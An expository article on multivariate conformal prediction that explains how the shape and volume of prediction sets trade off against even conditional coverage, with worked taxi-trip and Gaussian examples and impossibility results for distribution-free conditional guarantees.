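# Prediction-set volume and conditional coverage in multivariate conformal prediction: the trade-off and how to judge methods on both

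## Prediction sets for several outputs, and two meanings of 90% coverage

Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictive model into a set of possible answers that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the technique from the late 1990s onwards. It has since spread through machine learning, largely because it works with any model and assumes very little about the data.

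When the output is a single number, the prediction set is usually an interval. Many problems have several outputs, such as a patient's blood pressure and cholesterol level. With d outputs, the prediction set C(x) for an input x is a region in d-dimensional space, and its size is its volume, which is length in one dimension and area in two. For example, *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (Dheur, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) uses New York taxi trips to compare methods. The input is information about the passenger, the outputs are the coordinates of the drop-off point, and the prediction set is a region of the map.

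### Split conformal prediction

The version in commonest use, split conformal prediction, divides the available data into two parts and proceeds as follows.

1. Fit a base model on the first part. It may predict a single point, estimate a probability density, or generate random samples of possible answers.
2. From the base model, construct a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse the answer y fits the model's prediction at x. For the taxi, the distance in kilometres between y and the predicted drop-off point will do.
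3. Compute the score of each of the n examples in the second part, the calibration set. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here 1−α is the target coverage and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input x, return every y whose score s(x, y) is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the calibration set holds nine trips, and the model missed the true drop-off points by 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 4.0 km. For 80% coverage, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is 2.6 km and the prediction set is a disc of that radius around the predicted point, with an area of about 21 km². For 90%, k = 9, so the threshold rises to 4.0 km and the area to about 50 km². For 95%, k = ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but there are only nine scores, so the threshold is infinite by convention and the prediction set is the whole map. A finite threshold at 90% requires at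 least nine calibration trips.

The procedure's guarantee relies on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that no reordering of the calibration examples and the new example changes their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Calibration trips from January and a new trip in July may well not be exchangeable.

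The proof is short. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new example's true answer. The base model came from separate data, so s is a fixed function, and a fixed function of exchangeable examples gives exchangeable scores. Assume for the moment that no two scores tie. Then Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n+1 among all n+1 scores. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, and this happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ranks among the k smallest of the n+1. Therefore

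P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) = k/(n+1), with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

Rounding up adds less than one to (n+1)(1−α), so the coverage is at least 1−α and less than 1−α + 1/(n+1). With a 90% target, the coverage is exactly 9/10 for nine trips and 12/13, or about 92%, for twelve. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound must also include the probability that the new score equals one of the old ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives this argument in full, along with several other proofs.

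The proof does not depend on the quality of the base model, so coverage holds even when the model is poor. But a poor model has large calibration errors, which lead to a large threshold and a large set. Set size therefore depends on both the model and the score, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in implementing the method.

### When the answer is a vector

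The procedure sorts errors, which requires an order. Unlike numbers, vectors have no canonical order, as Klein, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multivariate Conformal Prediction using Optimal Transport*. For example, it is not obvious whether missing the drop-off point by 2 km to the east is worse than missing it by 1.5 km to the east and 1.5 km to the north. The usual solution is a score that reduces the whole error to one number. The choice of score determines both the order and the shape of the prediction set, because the set consists of all answers whose score is below the threshold.

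| Score of an answer y at input x | Shape of the prediction set | What the base model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error among the d outputs | Box | A point prediction |
| Length of the error vector | Ball | A point prediction |
| Length of the error vector after rescaling by the errors' covariance | Ellipsoid | A point prediction and a covariance estimate |
| Minus the estimated density at y | Density level set | A conditional density |
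| Estimated probability of all answers at least as dense as y | Highest density region | A conditional density |
| Distance from y to the nearest of L random samples | Union of L balls | A way to draw samples |

The two density-based rows differ in their density cut-offs. A density level set uses the same cut-off at every input, whereas a highest density region, which is the smallest set with a given probability at one input, has a cut-off that varies from input to input.

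The shape can change the volume a good deal. Suppose the taxi model's east-west and north-south errors are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 3 km and 1 km, and the calibration set is very large. At 90% coverage, the score built on the largest error gives a square of about 97 km². The length of the error vector gives a disc of about 80 km². The rescaled length gives an ellipse of about 43 km², roughly half the area of the disc. A rectangle with sides in proportion to the two standard deviations comes close to the ellipse, at 46 km². If the long axis of the errors is turned by 45 degrees, the two coordinates become correlated. The ellipse keeps its area, but any rectangle with sides along the compass directions then needs more than 54 km².

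Another common way to build a box is to calibrate each output separately at the stricter level 1−α/d, so that the d miss probabilities add up to at most α. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes this method, called the Bonferroni correction, alongside norm-based scores. For the taxi at 90% coverage, each of the two coordinates gets a 95% interval.

An ellipse is a single connected region, so when the likely outcomes are in separate places, it also covers the space between them. For a passenger who leaves an office with a suitcase and may be going home or to the airport, that space includes the streets in between. Density level sets and unions of balls can split into separate pieces. Thurin, Nadjahi and Boyer (2025), in *Optimal Transport-based Conformal Prediction*, built sets with no prescribed shape by mapping the error vectors onto a ball and ranking them by their distance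 from its centre. They tested these free-form sets on simulated two-output data with errors from a mixture of Gaussians, using 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% coverage target. Boxes, ellipses and free-form sets all reached the target, and the free-form sets had the smallest volume. The errors had the same distribution at every input, so the comparison isolates the effect of shape.

A prediction set can have the wrong shape and still have nearly the right coverage. *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (2026) shows this in theory for a Gaussian density model used on an answer whose distribution has two peaks. The model's ellipsoids have the wrong shape, but a suitable two-stage calibration keeps their coverage error small.

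The score also determines how the set changes with the input. With plain distance as the score, every trip gets a disc of the same radius, however easy the destination is to guess. Dheur and colleagues show two taxi trips at an 80% target, comparing a union of balls with one radius for all inputs to a variant whose radius adapts to the input. For the trip with low uncertainty, the set had size 8.67 with the fixed radius and 8.2 with the adaptive one. For the trip with high uncertainty, the adaptive radius was larger and gave the larger set. Both variants satisfy the same theorem but spread the coverage differently over the trips.

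### Coverage of which trips?

The probability in the theorem is marginal coverage, the chance that the set contains the answer, averaged over all inputs and all possible calibration sets. Suppose 80% of trips are daytime rides whose sets contain the drop-off point 95% of the time, and the other 20% are night rides whose sets contain it 70% of the time. Average coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the guarantee holds.

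Conditional coverage is the probability for one given input,

p(x) = P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x),

and the ideal is p(x) = 1−α for every x. Some authors ask only that p(x) be at least 1−α. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, ask for equality, which also rules out sets that cover too often. Averaging p(x) over the inputs gives back the marginal coverage, so the conditional ideal implies the marginal one, while the taxi figures show that the converse fails. With continuous inputs, no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution and still return informative sets.

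Coverage within named groups lies between the two. It is the probability P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) for a group G, such as night rides. To guarantee it, the analyst fixes the groups before looking at the calibration data and computes a separate threshold from each group's scores. The earlier proof then applies within each group. Each threshold is based on fewer calibration examples, however, and if only eight of the calibration trips were night rides, the 90% set for a night ride would be the whole map. Group coverage is still an average, so night rides to the airport and night rides to the suburbs can have very different coverage even when the group meets its target exactly. Group coverage amounts to conditional coverage only when the inputs take a few distinct values, each frequent enough to be its own group.

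Coverage also depends on which calibration set produced the threshold. If a company calibrates once and uses that threshold for a year, its long-run coverage is a fixed number that may be above or below 90%. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and no scores tie, this number follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution across possible calibration sets. For the nine taxi trips at a 90% target, that distribution is Beta(9, 1). Its mean is 90%, but the chance of long-run coverage below 80% is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. With 999 calibration trips, the standard deviation falls to just under one percentage point.

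Statisticians call this training-conditional coverage. In *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets*, Amann (2025) explains that it matters because practitioners care about the data set they have, while a marginal guarantee averages over all the data sets they could have drawn. Split conformal prediction has good training-conditional coverage, as the Beta distribution shows. Full conformal prediction can do badly. It is an older version that uses all the data for both fitting and calibration and refits the model for every candidate answer. With continuous inputs, some contrived scores give it zero coverage, conditional on the training data, with probability close to α. Amann proves that such failures disappear in large samples if the score is bounded in probability and barely changes when one example is removed from the data, at least for slightly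 enlarged sets.

The word "conditional" in a paper's title can therefore refer either to the training data or to the new input, and the distinction matters in practice. More calibration data brings the long-run coverage of the taxi sets closer to 90%, but it does not remove the gap between 95% coverage by day and 70% by night, because the threshold converges to a value that produces that gap.

### Why size and evenness both matter

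Coverage alone is easy to achieve. A procedure that ignores the data and returns the whole map with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise has exactly 90% marginal coverage, as well as 90% conditional coverage for every trip and 90% coverage in every group. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this construction to show that a coverage statement is of little use without a statement about size. A dispatcher who wants to place the next free car near the drop-off point needs a set small enough to rule out most of the city, and a doctor who must choose a treatment needs a range of blood pressure and cholesterol values that does not include both healthy and dangerous ones. Researchers therefore call a method more efficient when its sets are smaller at the same coverage.

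Even coverage matters because a person who uses a prediction set has one particular input and usually knows something about it. A taxi driver on a night ride may be told that the set is right 90% of the time. That is true of taxi trips in general, but at night the figure is 70%, and the extra coverage during the day doesn't help this driver. The same problem affects patients whose age or illness puts them in a group where the sets miss more often. These are also the patients for whom the model is least certain and a doctor is most likely to consult the set.

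## Why the smallest sets on average cover some inputs less than others

Making prediction sets as small as possible on average lowers coverage where the answer is least certain. This follows from the optimisation problem, so it happens even when the analyst knows the true distribution of the answer at every input, and a better base model will not prevent it.

### Two problems with the same objective

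Write |C(x)| for the volume of the prediction set at input x and p(y | x) for the conditional density of the answer, and suppose for now that the analyst knows this density. Two optimisation problems then compete. Both minimise the expected volume E|C(X)|, the average over inputs, but under different constraints:

- the marginal problem requires P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1−α;
- the conditional problem requires P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1−α for every x.

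*Set-valued classification* (2021) reviews the corresponding problem for class labels and also organises the field by whether an analyst constrains size or error at each input or only on average. This choice changes which sets are optimal.

Any method with conditional coverage also has marginal coverage, so the smallest average volume under conditional coverage can never be below the smallest under marginal coverage. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, make this observation about sets that must be valid for each of several data sources, such as different hospitals. Finding how large the gap is and which inputs lose coverage requires solving both problems.

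### One density threshold, or one for each input

To solve the marginal problem, attach a multiplier λ > 0 to the coverage constraint and form

L(C) = E|C(X)| − λ [P(Y ∈ C(X)) − (1−α)].

Volume and probability are both integrals over the set, so this equals

L(C) = E[ ∫ (1 − λ p(y | X)) dy ] + λ(1−α),

where the integral runs over the answers y in C(X). An answer y in the set at input x contributes 1 − λp(y | x). To make L as small as possible, include every answer for which this is negative and leave out the rest. The solution is

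C(x) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ t}, with t = 1/λ.

Since λ is a single number, the density threshold t is the same at every input. The coverage constraint sets t to the α-quantile of p(Y | X), so with a 90% target, 90% of true answers have a conditional density of at least t.

No other sets with marginal coverage of at least 1−α have a smaller average volume. Let C be these sets and C′ any others with that coverage. Then E|C′| ≥ L(C′) ≥ L(C) = E|C|. The first inequality holds because C′ has no coverage shortfall, the second because C minimises L, and the equality because C has coverage of exactly 1−α.

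Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved this result for class labels, where the number of labels in the set replaces its volume. They derive it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests. Under the lemma, among all regions over which a function f integrates to at least 1−α, the integral of a second function g is smallest over a region where f/g exceeds a threshold t. Here f is the joint density of input and answer and g is the density of the input alone, so f/g is the conditional density. The lemma does not need discrete labels, so it also applies to volume. If many answers have a density of exactly t, the optimal sets include only some of them, or include them at random.

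The conditional problem has one constraint for each input and therefore one multiplier λ(x) for each input. The same steps lead to

C(x) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ t(x)}, with t(x) = 1/λ(x),

where t(x) is the value that gives the set at x a probability of exactly 1−α. These sets are the highest density regions. Braun, Jordan and Bach (2026), in *Super-Level-Set Regression*, work on this version for vector answers and note that two earlier volume-minimising methods had relaxed it to marginal coverage.

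The multiplier has to vary with the input because a constant one leads back to the marginal problem. Bach (2025) shows this in *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs*. With a constant λ, the average over inputs of λ[P(Y ∉ C(X) | X) − α] is λ[P(Y ∉ C(X)) − α], which depends only on the average of the individual miss rates.

*Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) also treats cases between marginal and conditional coverage. It chooses a class of functions of the input and requires that, for every f in the class, the average of f(X) times the coverage error be zero. Constant functions give marginal coverage, functions that are constant within each of several groups give group coverage, and all functions together give conditional coverage. The Lagrange multiplier belongs to the same class as f, so group coverage leads to one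 density threshold per group.

Dheur and colleagues compare conformal versions of the two solutions that use an estimated density, called DR-CP (global threshold) and C-HDR (highest density regions). As *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* points out, a common density level gives coverage that varies with x even when the density estimate is exactly right. Coverage is also uneven in small samples. In *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, Li (2026) uses 1/p(y | x) as the score, which ranks answers just as a global density threshold does. With a randomised and suitably weighted calibration step, this score gives the smallest expected length of any valid rule at every calibration sample size.

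### The price of a percentage point

Let Vₓ(c) be the volume of the smallest set with coverage c at input x. Clémençon and Thomas (2017), in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, studied this function as a way of ranking unusual observations. They proved that it is convex and that its slope is

Vₓ′(c) = 1/t,

where t is the density at the boundary of the smallest set. The formula has a simple geometric reading. To raise coverage by a small amount ε, add a thin layer around the boundary. The density there is t, so the layer needs a volume of ε/t. The slope is thus the price of coverage at that input, and the multiplier λ in the marginal problem is the same price.

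Volume is convex in coverage, so each additional percentage point of coverage adds more volume than the last. This happens because the smallest set includes the answers with the highest probability density first, leaving only those with lower density. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) finds the same behaviour in a lower bound on the size of label sets, which increases less from 80% to 81% coverage than from 95% to 96%. For two outputs with round Gaussian noise, the step from 95% to 96% adds more than four times as much area as the step from 80% to 81%.

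The marginal problem fixes the average coverage and distributes it over the inputs to minimize average area. If an extra percentage point of coverage adds 5 units of area at one input and 1 unit at an equally common one, moving a point from the first input to the second reduces their combined area by 4 units. Each such move lowers the area per extra point at the first input and raises it at the second, and moving coverage stops helping when the two are equal. The boundary densities are then equal too, which is the global threshold again. At the same coverage, an extra point adds more area at noisy inputs than at easy ones, so noisy inputs lose coverage and easy inputs gain it.

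In this context, how "noisy" an input is depends on the density of its outcomes, not the distance between them, because density determines how much volume each extra point of coverage adds. Suppose the passenger is equally likely to go home or to the airport, the two places are 20 km apart, and drop-offs around each follow a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 km. Along the line between the two places, the drop-off point has a standard deviation of about 10 km. Yet an extra percentage point of coverage adds only twice as much area as it would for a passenger with one such cluster, because the smallest set is two small discs. If the drop-offs instead followed a single Gaussian with the same overall standard deviations, it would add about ten times as much area as for the one-cluster passenger.

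### An example with two groups

Suppose that inputs come from two equally common groups, that there are two outputs, and that the errors are round Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 1 in the easy group and σ = 3 in the noisy one. The target is 90%. The smallest set with coverage c is a disc around the predicted point with area

V(c) = 2πσ² ln(1/(1−c)),

and the density at its edge is (1−c)/(2πσ²).

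With 90% coverage in both groups, the area is 14.5 in the easy group and 130.2 in the noisy one, with a mean of 72.3. At that level, the area grows by 0.63 units per extra percentage point of coverage in the easy group and by 5.65 in the noisy one, nine times as much.

To minimize mean area at 90% marginal coverage, the density at the edge of the set must be the same in both groups, so the miss probability in the noisy group must be nine times that in the easy group. Since the two must average 10%, they are 18% and 2%. Coverage is therefore 98% in the easy group and 82% in the noisy one, with areas of 24.6 and 97.0. The mean area is 60.8, which is 16% less than with even coverage. At this optimum, area grows at a rate of 3.14 units per percentage point of coverage in both groups.

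A third option is the plain distance score, which gives every input a disc of the same size. The disc needs an area of 91.0 to reach 90% coverage on average. It covers almost every answer in the easy group and 80% in the noisy one. This disc is larger than the average set from either of the other solutions, and its coverage is less even.

Kiyani and colleagues worked through a similar case with one output, where the noise is greater for negative inputs than for positive ones. They considered every pair of interval widths, one for negative inputs and one for positive inputs, that gives 90% marginal coverage, and computed the average length for each pair. The average was shortest when the conditional density at the ends of the intervals was the same for negative and positive inputs. Equal widths, which split conformal prediction produces, and equal coverage both gave longer intervals on average.

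In the two-group example, the noisy group's coverage cannot fall below 80%, because the easy group's coverage cannot exceed 100%. A rarer group's coverage can fall further, even to zero. Suppose that only 5% of inputs are noisy, with σ = 5, and the rest have σ = 1. The marginal optimum then covers 94.7% of answers in the common group and returns the empty set for every input in the rare group, because the density there is below the global threshold even at its peak. Average coverage is still 90%, and the mean area is 45% smaller than if both groups were covered at 90%.

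Sadinle and colleagues found empty sets of this kind in classification and suggest filling them with the label that an ordinary classifier predicts. Dheur and colleagues show them in a simulated problem with two outputs, where the global threshold gave an empty set at a noisy input when the target coverage was 20% or 40%. Filling an empty set with the predicted value does not help when outputs are continuous, because a single point has zero volume and zero probability of being exactly right.

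### Between the two solutions

An analyst need not choose one extreme or the other. In the two-group example, let the easy group have coverage 90% + δ and the noisy group 90% − δ, so that the marginal coverage stays at 90% and the coverage deviation, the average distance from the target, is δ. The mean area is

A(δ) = π [ln(1/(0.1−δ)) + 9 ln(1/(0.1+δ))].

Varying δ from 0 to 8 percentage points traces the size–coverage frontier, the pairs of average volume and coverage deviation where neither can be reduced without increasing the other.

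| Sets | Coverage, σ = 1 | Coverage, σ = 3 | Area, σ = 1 | Area, σ = 3 | Mean area | Coverage deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even coverage | 90% | 90% | 14.5 | 130.2 | 72.3 | 0 |
| Frontier | 92% | 88% | 15.9 | 119.9 | 67.9 | 2 |
| Frontier | 94% | 86% | 17.7 | 111.2 | 64.4 | 4 |
| Frontier | 96% | 84% | 20.2 | 103.6 | 61.9 | 6 |
| Smallest mean area | 98% | 82% | 24.6 | 97.0 | 60.8 | 8 |
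| Same disc for all | about 100% | 80% | 91.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 10 |

Coverages of 94% and 86% achieve about 68% of the volume minimum's saving with half its deviation. The frontier is steep at even coverage and flattens toward the volume minimum, so the first percentage point of deviation saves 2.4 units of mean area and the eighth saves 0.3.

At even coverage, an extra point of coverage adds nine times as much area in the noisy group as in the other group, so shifting even a little coverage away from the noisy group reduces the mean area. At the volume minimum, an extra point adds the same area in both groups, so a small shift in either direction barely changes the mean. From there, an analyst can return to 84% coverage in the noisy group and 96% in the other, which removes a quarter of the deviation and adds less than 2% to the area.

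*Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* has an exact formula that separates the two effects. For any set at x, the volume in excess of the highest density region is

(p(x) − (1−α))/t(x) + a remainder that is never negative.

Here p(x) is the set's conditional coverage and t(x) is the density threshold of the highest density region. The first term is the coverage error times the volume added per unit of coverage, measured at even coverage. When the sets are highest density regions, the remainder grows roughly with the square of the coverage error. At the volume minimum in the example, the first term averages −20.1 and the remainder +8.5, so the average volume is 11.6 lower than at even coverage. With half the coverage error, the first term halves to −10.1 but the remainder falls to about a quarter, +2.1, and the average volume is still 7.9 lower.

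With more than two kinds of input, sets on the frontier can cover some inputs at exactly the target rate while others still deviate, rather than shrinking every coverage error in proportion. Adding a penalty of μ times the coverage deviation to the marginal problem traces out this frontier. The solution depends on how fast a set's volume grows with its coverage. This rate is λ − μ for inputs covered above the target and λ + μ for inputs covered below it. An input stays at 90% if its rate at exactly 90% coverage lies between these two values. At the 94% and 86% point of the example, the two values are 1.05 and 4.04 units of volume per percentage point. A third, equally common group with σ = 2 would have a rate of 2.51 at 90% coverage, so at this penalty it would keep 90%, and only the easiest and noisiest groups would deviate.

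The relative saving also depends on the target coverage. In the two-group example, the marginal optimum saves 11.6 units of area at both the 90% and 99% targets, but the sets with even coverage are twice as large at 99%, so the saving there is only 8% of their area. At the 99% target, the marginal optimum covers 99.8% of the easy group and 98.2% of the noisy group, so it still misses nine times as often in the noisy group.

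### More outputs make the conflict larger

With d outputs, the smallest set for round Gaussian noise is a ball of volume

V(c) = [π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] × σᵈ × (χ²_d(c))^(d/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and χ²_d(c) is the c-quantile of the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. Clémençon and Thomas give the more general version for an ellipsoid, in which the product of the d standard deviations takes the place of σᵈ.

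When two groups have equal coverage, the extra volume needed to raise a group's coverage by one percentage point is proportional to σᵈ, where σ is the group's standard deviation and d is the number of outputs. If the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the noisy group needs 3 times as much extra volume as the easy group with one output, 9 times as much with two, and 59,049 times as much with ten. The sets with the smallest average volume for a given marginal coverage therefore cover the noisy group less often than the easy group.

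| Outputs | Coverage, σ = 1 | Coverage, σ = 3 | Fall in mean volume from even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.9% | 84.1% | 5% |
| 2 | 98% | 82% | 16% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 80.3% | 42% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 80.0% | 58% |

With ten outputs, nearly all of the mean volume comes from the noisy group. The optimum covers the easy group almost completely, which makes that group's sets 53 times larger, but they still contribute only about 0.2% of the mean volume. The extra coverage there allows the noisy group's coverage to fall almost to 80%, the lowest value compatible with the target. With 100 outputs, the coverages would be almost the same, but the mean volume would be 95% smaller than if both groups were covered equally.

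These large savings in volume come from modest changes in length. With ten outputs, the radius of the noisy group's ball shrinks by only 8%, but its volume scales with the tenth power of the radius and shrinks by 58%. The example also assumes that the noise differs by a factor of three in every output. If it differed in only one of the ten, then at equal coverage, a small increase in coverage would take three times as much extra volume in the noisy group as in the other, just as with a single output. This ratio depends on the product of the outputs' standard deviations, which can vary enormously between inputs when many outputs become uncertain together.

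### When the two aims agree

The marginal and conditional problems have the same solution when the highest density regions at the target level have the same density threshold at every input. The simplest case is noise that does not depend on the input. In *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression*, Le Bars and Humbert (2025) use the example of a single output equal to a function of x plus Gaussian noise of constant variance. The smallest intervals are then centred on that function and have the same length at every input, so their coverage is also the same at every input. If the model predicts the function correctly, the plain distance score produces these intervals.

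The smallest sets on average can still cover all inputs equally when the noise differs between inputs. For example, two outputs might have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviations of 1 and 4 km for some trips and 2 and 2 km for others. The 90% region is a long ellipse for the first kind of trip and a disc for the second. The product of the standard deviations is 4 for both, so the regions have the same area and the same density at the edge. The sets with the smallest average area therefore cover both kinds of trip at exactly 90%. A method that gave every trip the same disc would miss this solution because the first kind needs an ellipse.

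Even when noise differs only slightly between inputs, minimising average volume can make coverage much less even while saving little volume. If the two groups in the earlier example had standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the marginal optimum would cover 93.8% and 86.2% of them respectively, and the mean area would fall by only 3%. When the noise levels are nearly equal, the gap in coverage grows in proportion to the difference in noise, while the saving grows with the square of that difference.

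A method that is not yet on the frontier can improve on both aims. For example, its sets may be larger than necessary because of their shape. *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* measures this by the shape loss, the extra volume of a set over the smallest set with the same coverage at the same input. In the two-group example, squares with 90% coverage in each group would have a mean area of 76.0, against 72.3 for discs. Replacing the squares with discs reduces the mean area by 5% and leaves every conditional coverage unchanged. A method with uneven coverage can use part of such a reduction to make its coverage more even.

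The other fault is in how coverage is distributed over inputs. The single disc for all inputs has no shape loss, since a centred disc is the smallest set for its coverage in either group. But it covers the easy group far beyond the level at which extra coverage would add the same area in both groups. Shifting coverage back to the noisy group, so that the easy group has 94% and the noisy group 86%, reduces the mean area from 91.0 to 64.4 and the deviation from 10 points to 4.

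Braun and colleagues compared conformal methods on real data and found that better conditional coverage often came with larger prediction sets, a trade-off they called fundamental. Two methods in such a comparison can differ in the shape of their sets and the quality of their base models, as well as in how they distribute coverage. So the method with more even coverage must have the larger average volume only when both methods are on the frontier.

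## What guaranteed conditional coverage costs in volume

The extra volume worked out so far for even coverage applies to an analyst who knows the distribution of the answer at every input. An analyst who has only a sample needs a further increase, because a method that guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution must make its sets large enough for distributions that the sample could not have revealed. This further increase remains even when all inputs are equally noisy, where the sets with the smallest average volume would already cover every input evenly.

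### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a method receives n independent examples from one distribution and guarantees

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1−α

for every possible distribution and almost every x, where the probability averages over samples as well as answers. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that its sets for a numerical answer then have infinite length with probability at least 1−α. This happens at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, which for continuous inputs means almost every input. It also happens under every distribution, so such a method returns useless sets even on the simplest data.

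The proof follows an argument that Lei and Wasserman (2012) gave for a single output in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and that argument works for vectors without changes.

1. Choose a tiny region E of inputs, with probability ε. Imagine a second distribution that differs from the true one only in E, where the answers are uniform over a box of volume V.
2. Under the second distribution, the chance that a set covers the answer at an input in E is the share of the box that the set fills. The guarantee therefore requires the set to fill at least 1−α of the box on average.
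3. With probability (1−ε)ⁿ, a sample of n examples contains nothing from E, and such a sample is equally likely under both distributions. The method then returns the same sets in either case. So under the true distribution too, its sets in E must fill at least 1−α−nε of the box on average.
4. Nothing limits V, so the expected volume is infinite.

In the taxi example, E might be the pickups at one street corner during one minute of the year. If E has a probability of one in a million, a sample of 1,000 trips will contain no trip from E 99.9% of the time, and at a 90% target the average prediction-set volume on E must be at least 0.899V.

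A city map has a finite area, which does limit V. If the box is the whole map, then by the same steps the sets must fill at least 90% of the map on average. A procedure that ignores the data and returns the whole map 90% of the time achieves exactly this, so no method with the guarantee can have smaller sets on average. In Vovk's version for class labels, the expected number of labels in the set is at least 1−α times the total number of labels.

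The conclusion depends on the assumptions about the data distribution. If an input recurs with positive probability, a method can calibrate using only past examples with that input and return small sets for it once there are enough examples. Restricting the class of distributions also helps. Vovk mentions sets by McCullagh and colleagues that have exact conditional coverage and a useful size when the data follow a Gaussian linear model.

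### Coverage on every sufficiently large region

The proof relies on regions too small to appear in the sample, so an obvious remedy is to ignore small regions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) studied this in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, requiring coverage of at least 1−α on every region of inputs that has probability at least δ. This requirement is marginal coverage when δ = 1 and becomes conditional coverage as δ approaches zero.

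A crude way to guarantee coverage of at least 1−α on every region of probability δ is to require marginal coverage of 1−αδ. Even if all the misses fall in one such region, the miss rate there is at most αδ/δ = α. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this method needs 99% marginal coverage to guarantee 90% coverage on every tenth of the inputs.

Barber and colleagues proved that hardly anything better exists. Let L(b) be the smallest average volume with marginal coverage b for an analyst who knows the distribution, which is the volume that a global density threshold achieves. If the inputs are continuous, any method that meets the requirement for all distributions has

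E|C(X)| ≥ the minimum over 0 ≤ c ≤ 1 of [(1−α)/(1−cα)] × L(1−cαδ).

They state this for one output, but the proof also works with volume in place of length. The case c = 1 is the crude solution. Smaller values of c describe a method that aims for higher marginal coverage and then returns the empty set at random often enough to bring coverage back down. With α = δ = 0.1, the first factor is never below 0.9 and the second is never below L(0.99), so the average volume is at least 90% of the volume required for 99% marginal coverage. For Gaussian noise, the minimum is at c = 1, so the bound is the full 99% volume. The bound doesn't depend on the sample size.

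The key step in the proof extends the guarantee from regions of inputs to sets of input–answer pairs. It starts with a very large finite pool of examples drawn from the true distribution. With continuous inputs, no two examples in the pool share an input, so each input in the pool determines its answer. For any set of pairs, such as those with surprising answers, the matching inputs in the pool therefore form a region. The guarantee must hold on that region because random draws from the pool are also a possible distribution. A sample of n such draws almost never repeats an example, so it is practically indistinguishable from one drawn from the true distribution. Coverage must therefore be at least 1−α on any set of input–answer pairs that has probability at least δ.

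Suppose for simplicity that a method returns the same sets for every sample and misses with overall probability m. If we group all the pairs it misses with enough others to bring the group's total probability to δ, the miss rate in the group is m/δ. This rate may not exceed α, so m is at most αδ, which is the crude solution again.

The table shows the resulting lower bound when the noise is spherical Gaussian and the same at every input. The bound is given as a multiple of the volume of the 90% ball, which an analyst who knew the distribution would use at every input.

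| Outputs | 90% coverage on every region with 10% of inputs | 90% coverage on every region with 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 22 |

With two outputs and a standard deviation of 1, discs of area 14.5 give exactly 90% coverage at every input if the distribution is known, while the guarantee requires an area of 28.9. None of this increase comes from differences between inputs. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, even coverage requires a mean area of 72.3 if the distribution is known, while guaranteed coverage on every subset containing a tenth of the inputs requires at least 133.1.

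The class of all regions is very large, and most of these regions are of no interest. Barber and colleagues therefore also considered smaller classes, such as all balls in input space, where each ball corresponds to patients similar to a given patient. Their method computes a threshold for each region in the class that contains enough calibration examples. For a new input, it uses the largest threshold among the regions that contain that input. The guarantee holds on every region in the class whose probability is at least δ.

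How much volume this takes depends on how finely the class of regions can divide the inputs. The standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points from which the class can pick out every possible subset. For balls, it is one more than the number of input variables. If the VC dimension is small relative to δn/(log n)², where n is the number of calibration examples, the sets are close to those the same construction would give if the distribution were known. With more than 2n input variables, balls are so flexible that the lower bound for all regions applies again, at least for methods that must also work with data that are merely exchangeable. Even when the VC dimension is small, an easy input receives the threshold of the noisiest region that contains it, which makes its set larger than necessary. The largest threshold may also be hard to compute.

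### Guarantees for groups and reweighted populations

Fixed groups, such as night rides, each with its own threshold, are the simplest limited class. The extra volume comes from having fewer calibration examples per threshold. For two outputs with round Gaussian errors and a correct point prediction, it can be calculated exactly. At a 90% target, a group with 9 calibration examples gets discs that are on average 23% larger than the true 90% disc. The excess is 11% with 19 examples, 2% with 99, and 0.2% with 999. In all four cases the group's coverage, averaged over calibration sets, is exactly 90%. Vovk's advice to avoid categories with fewer than about 100 examples fits these figures well.

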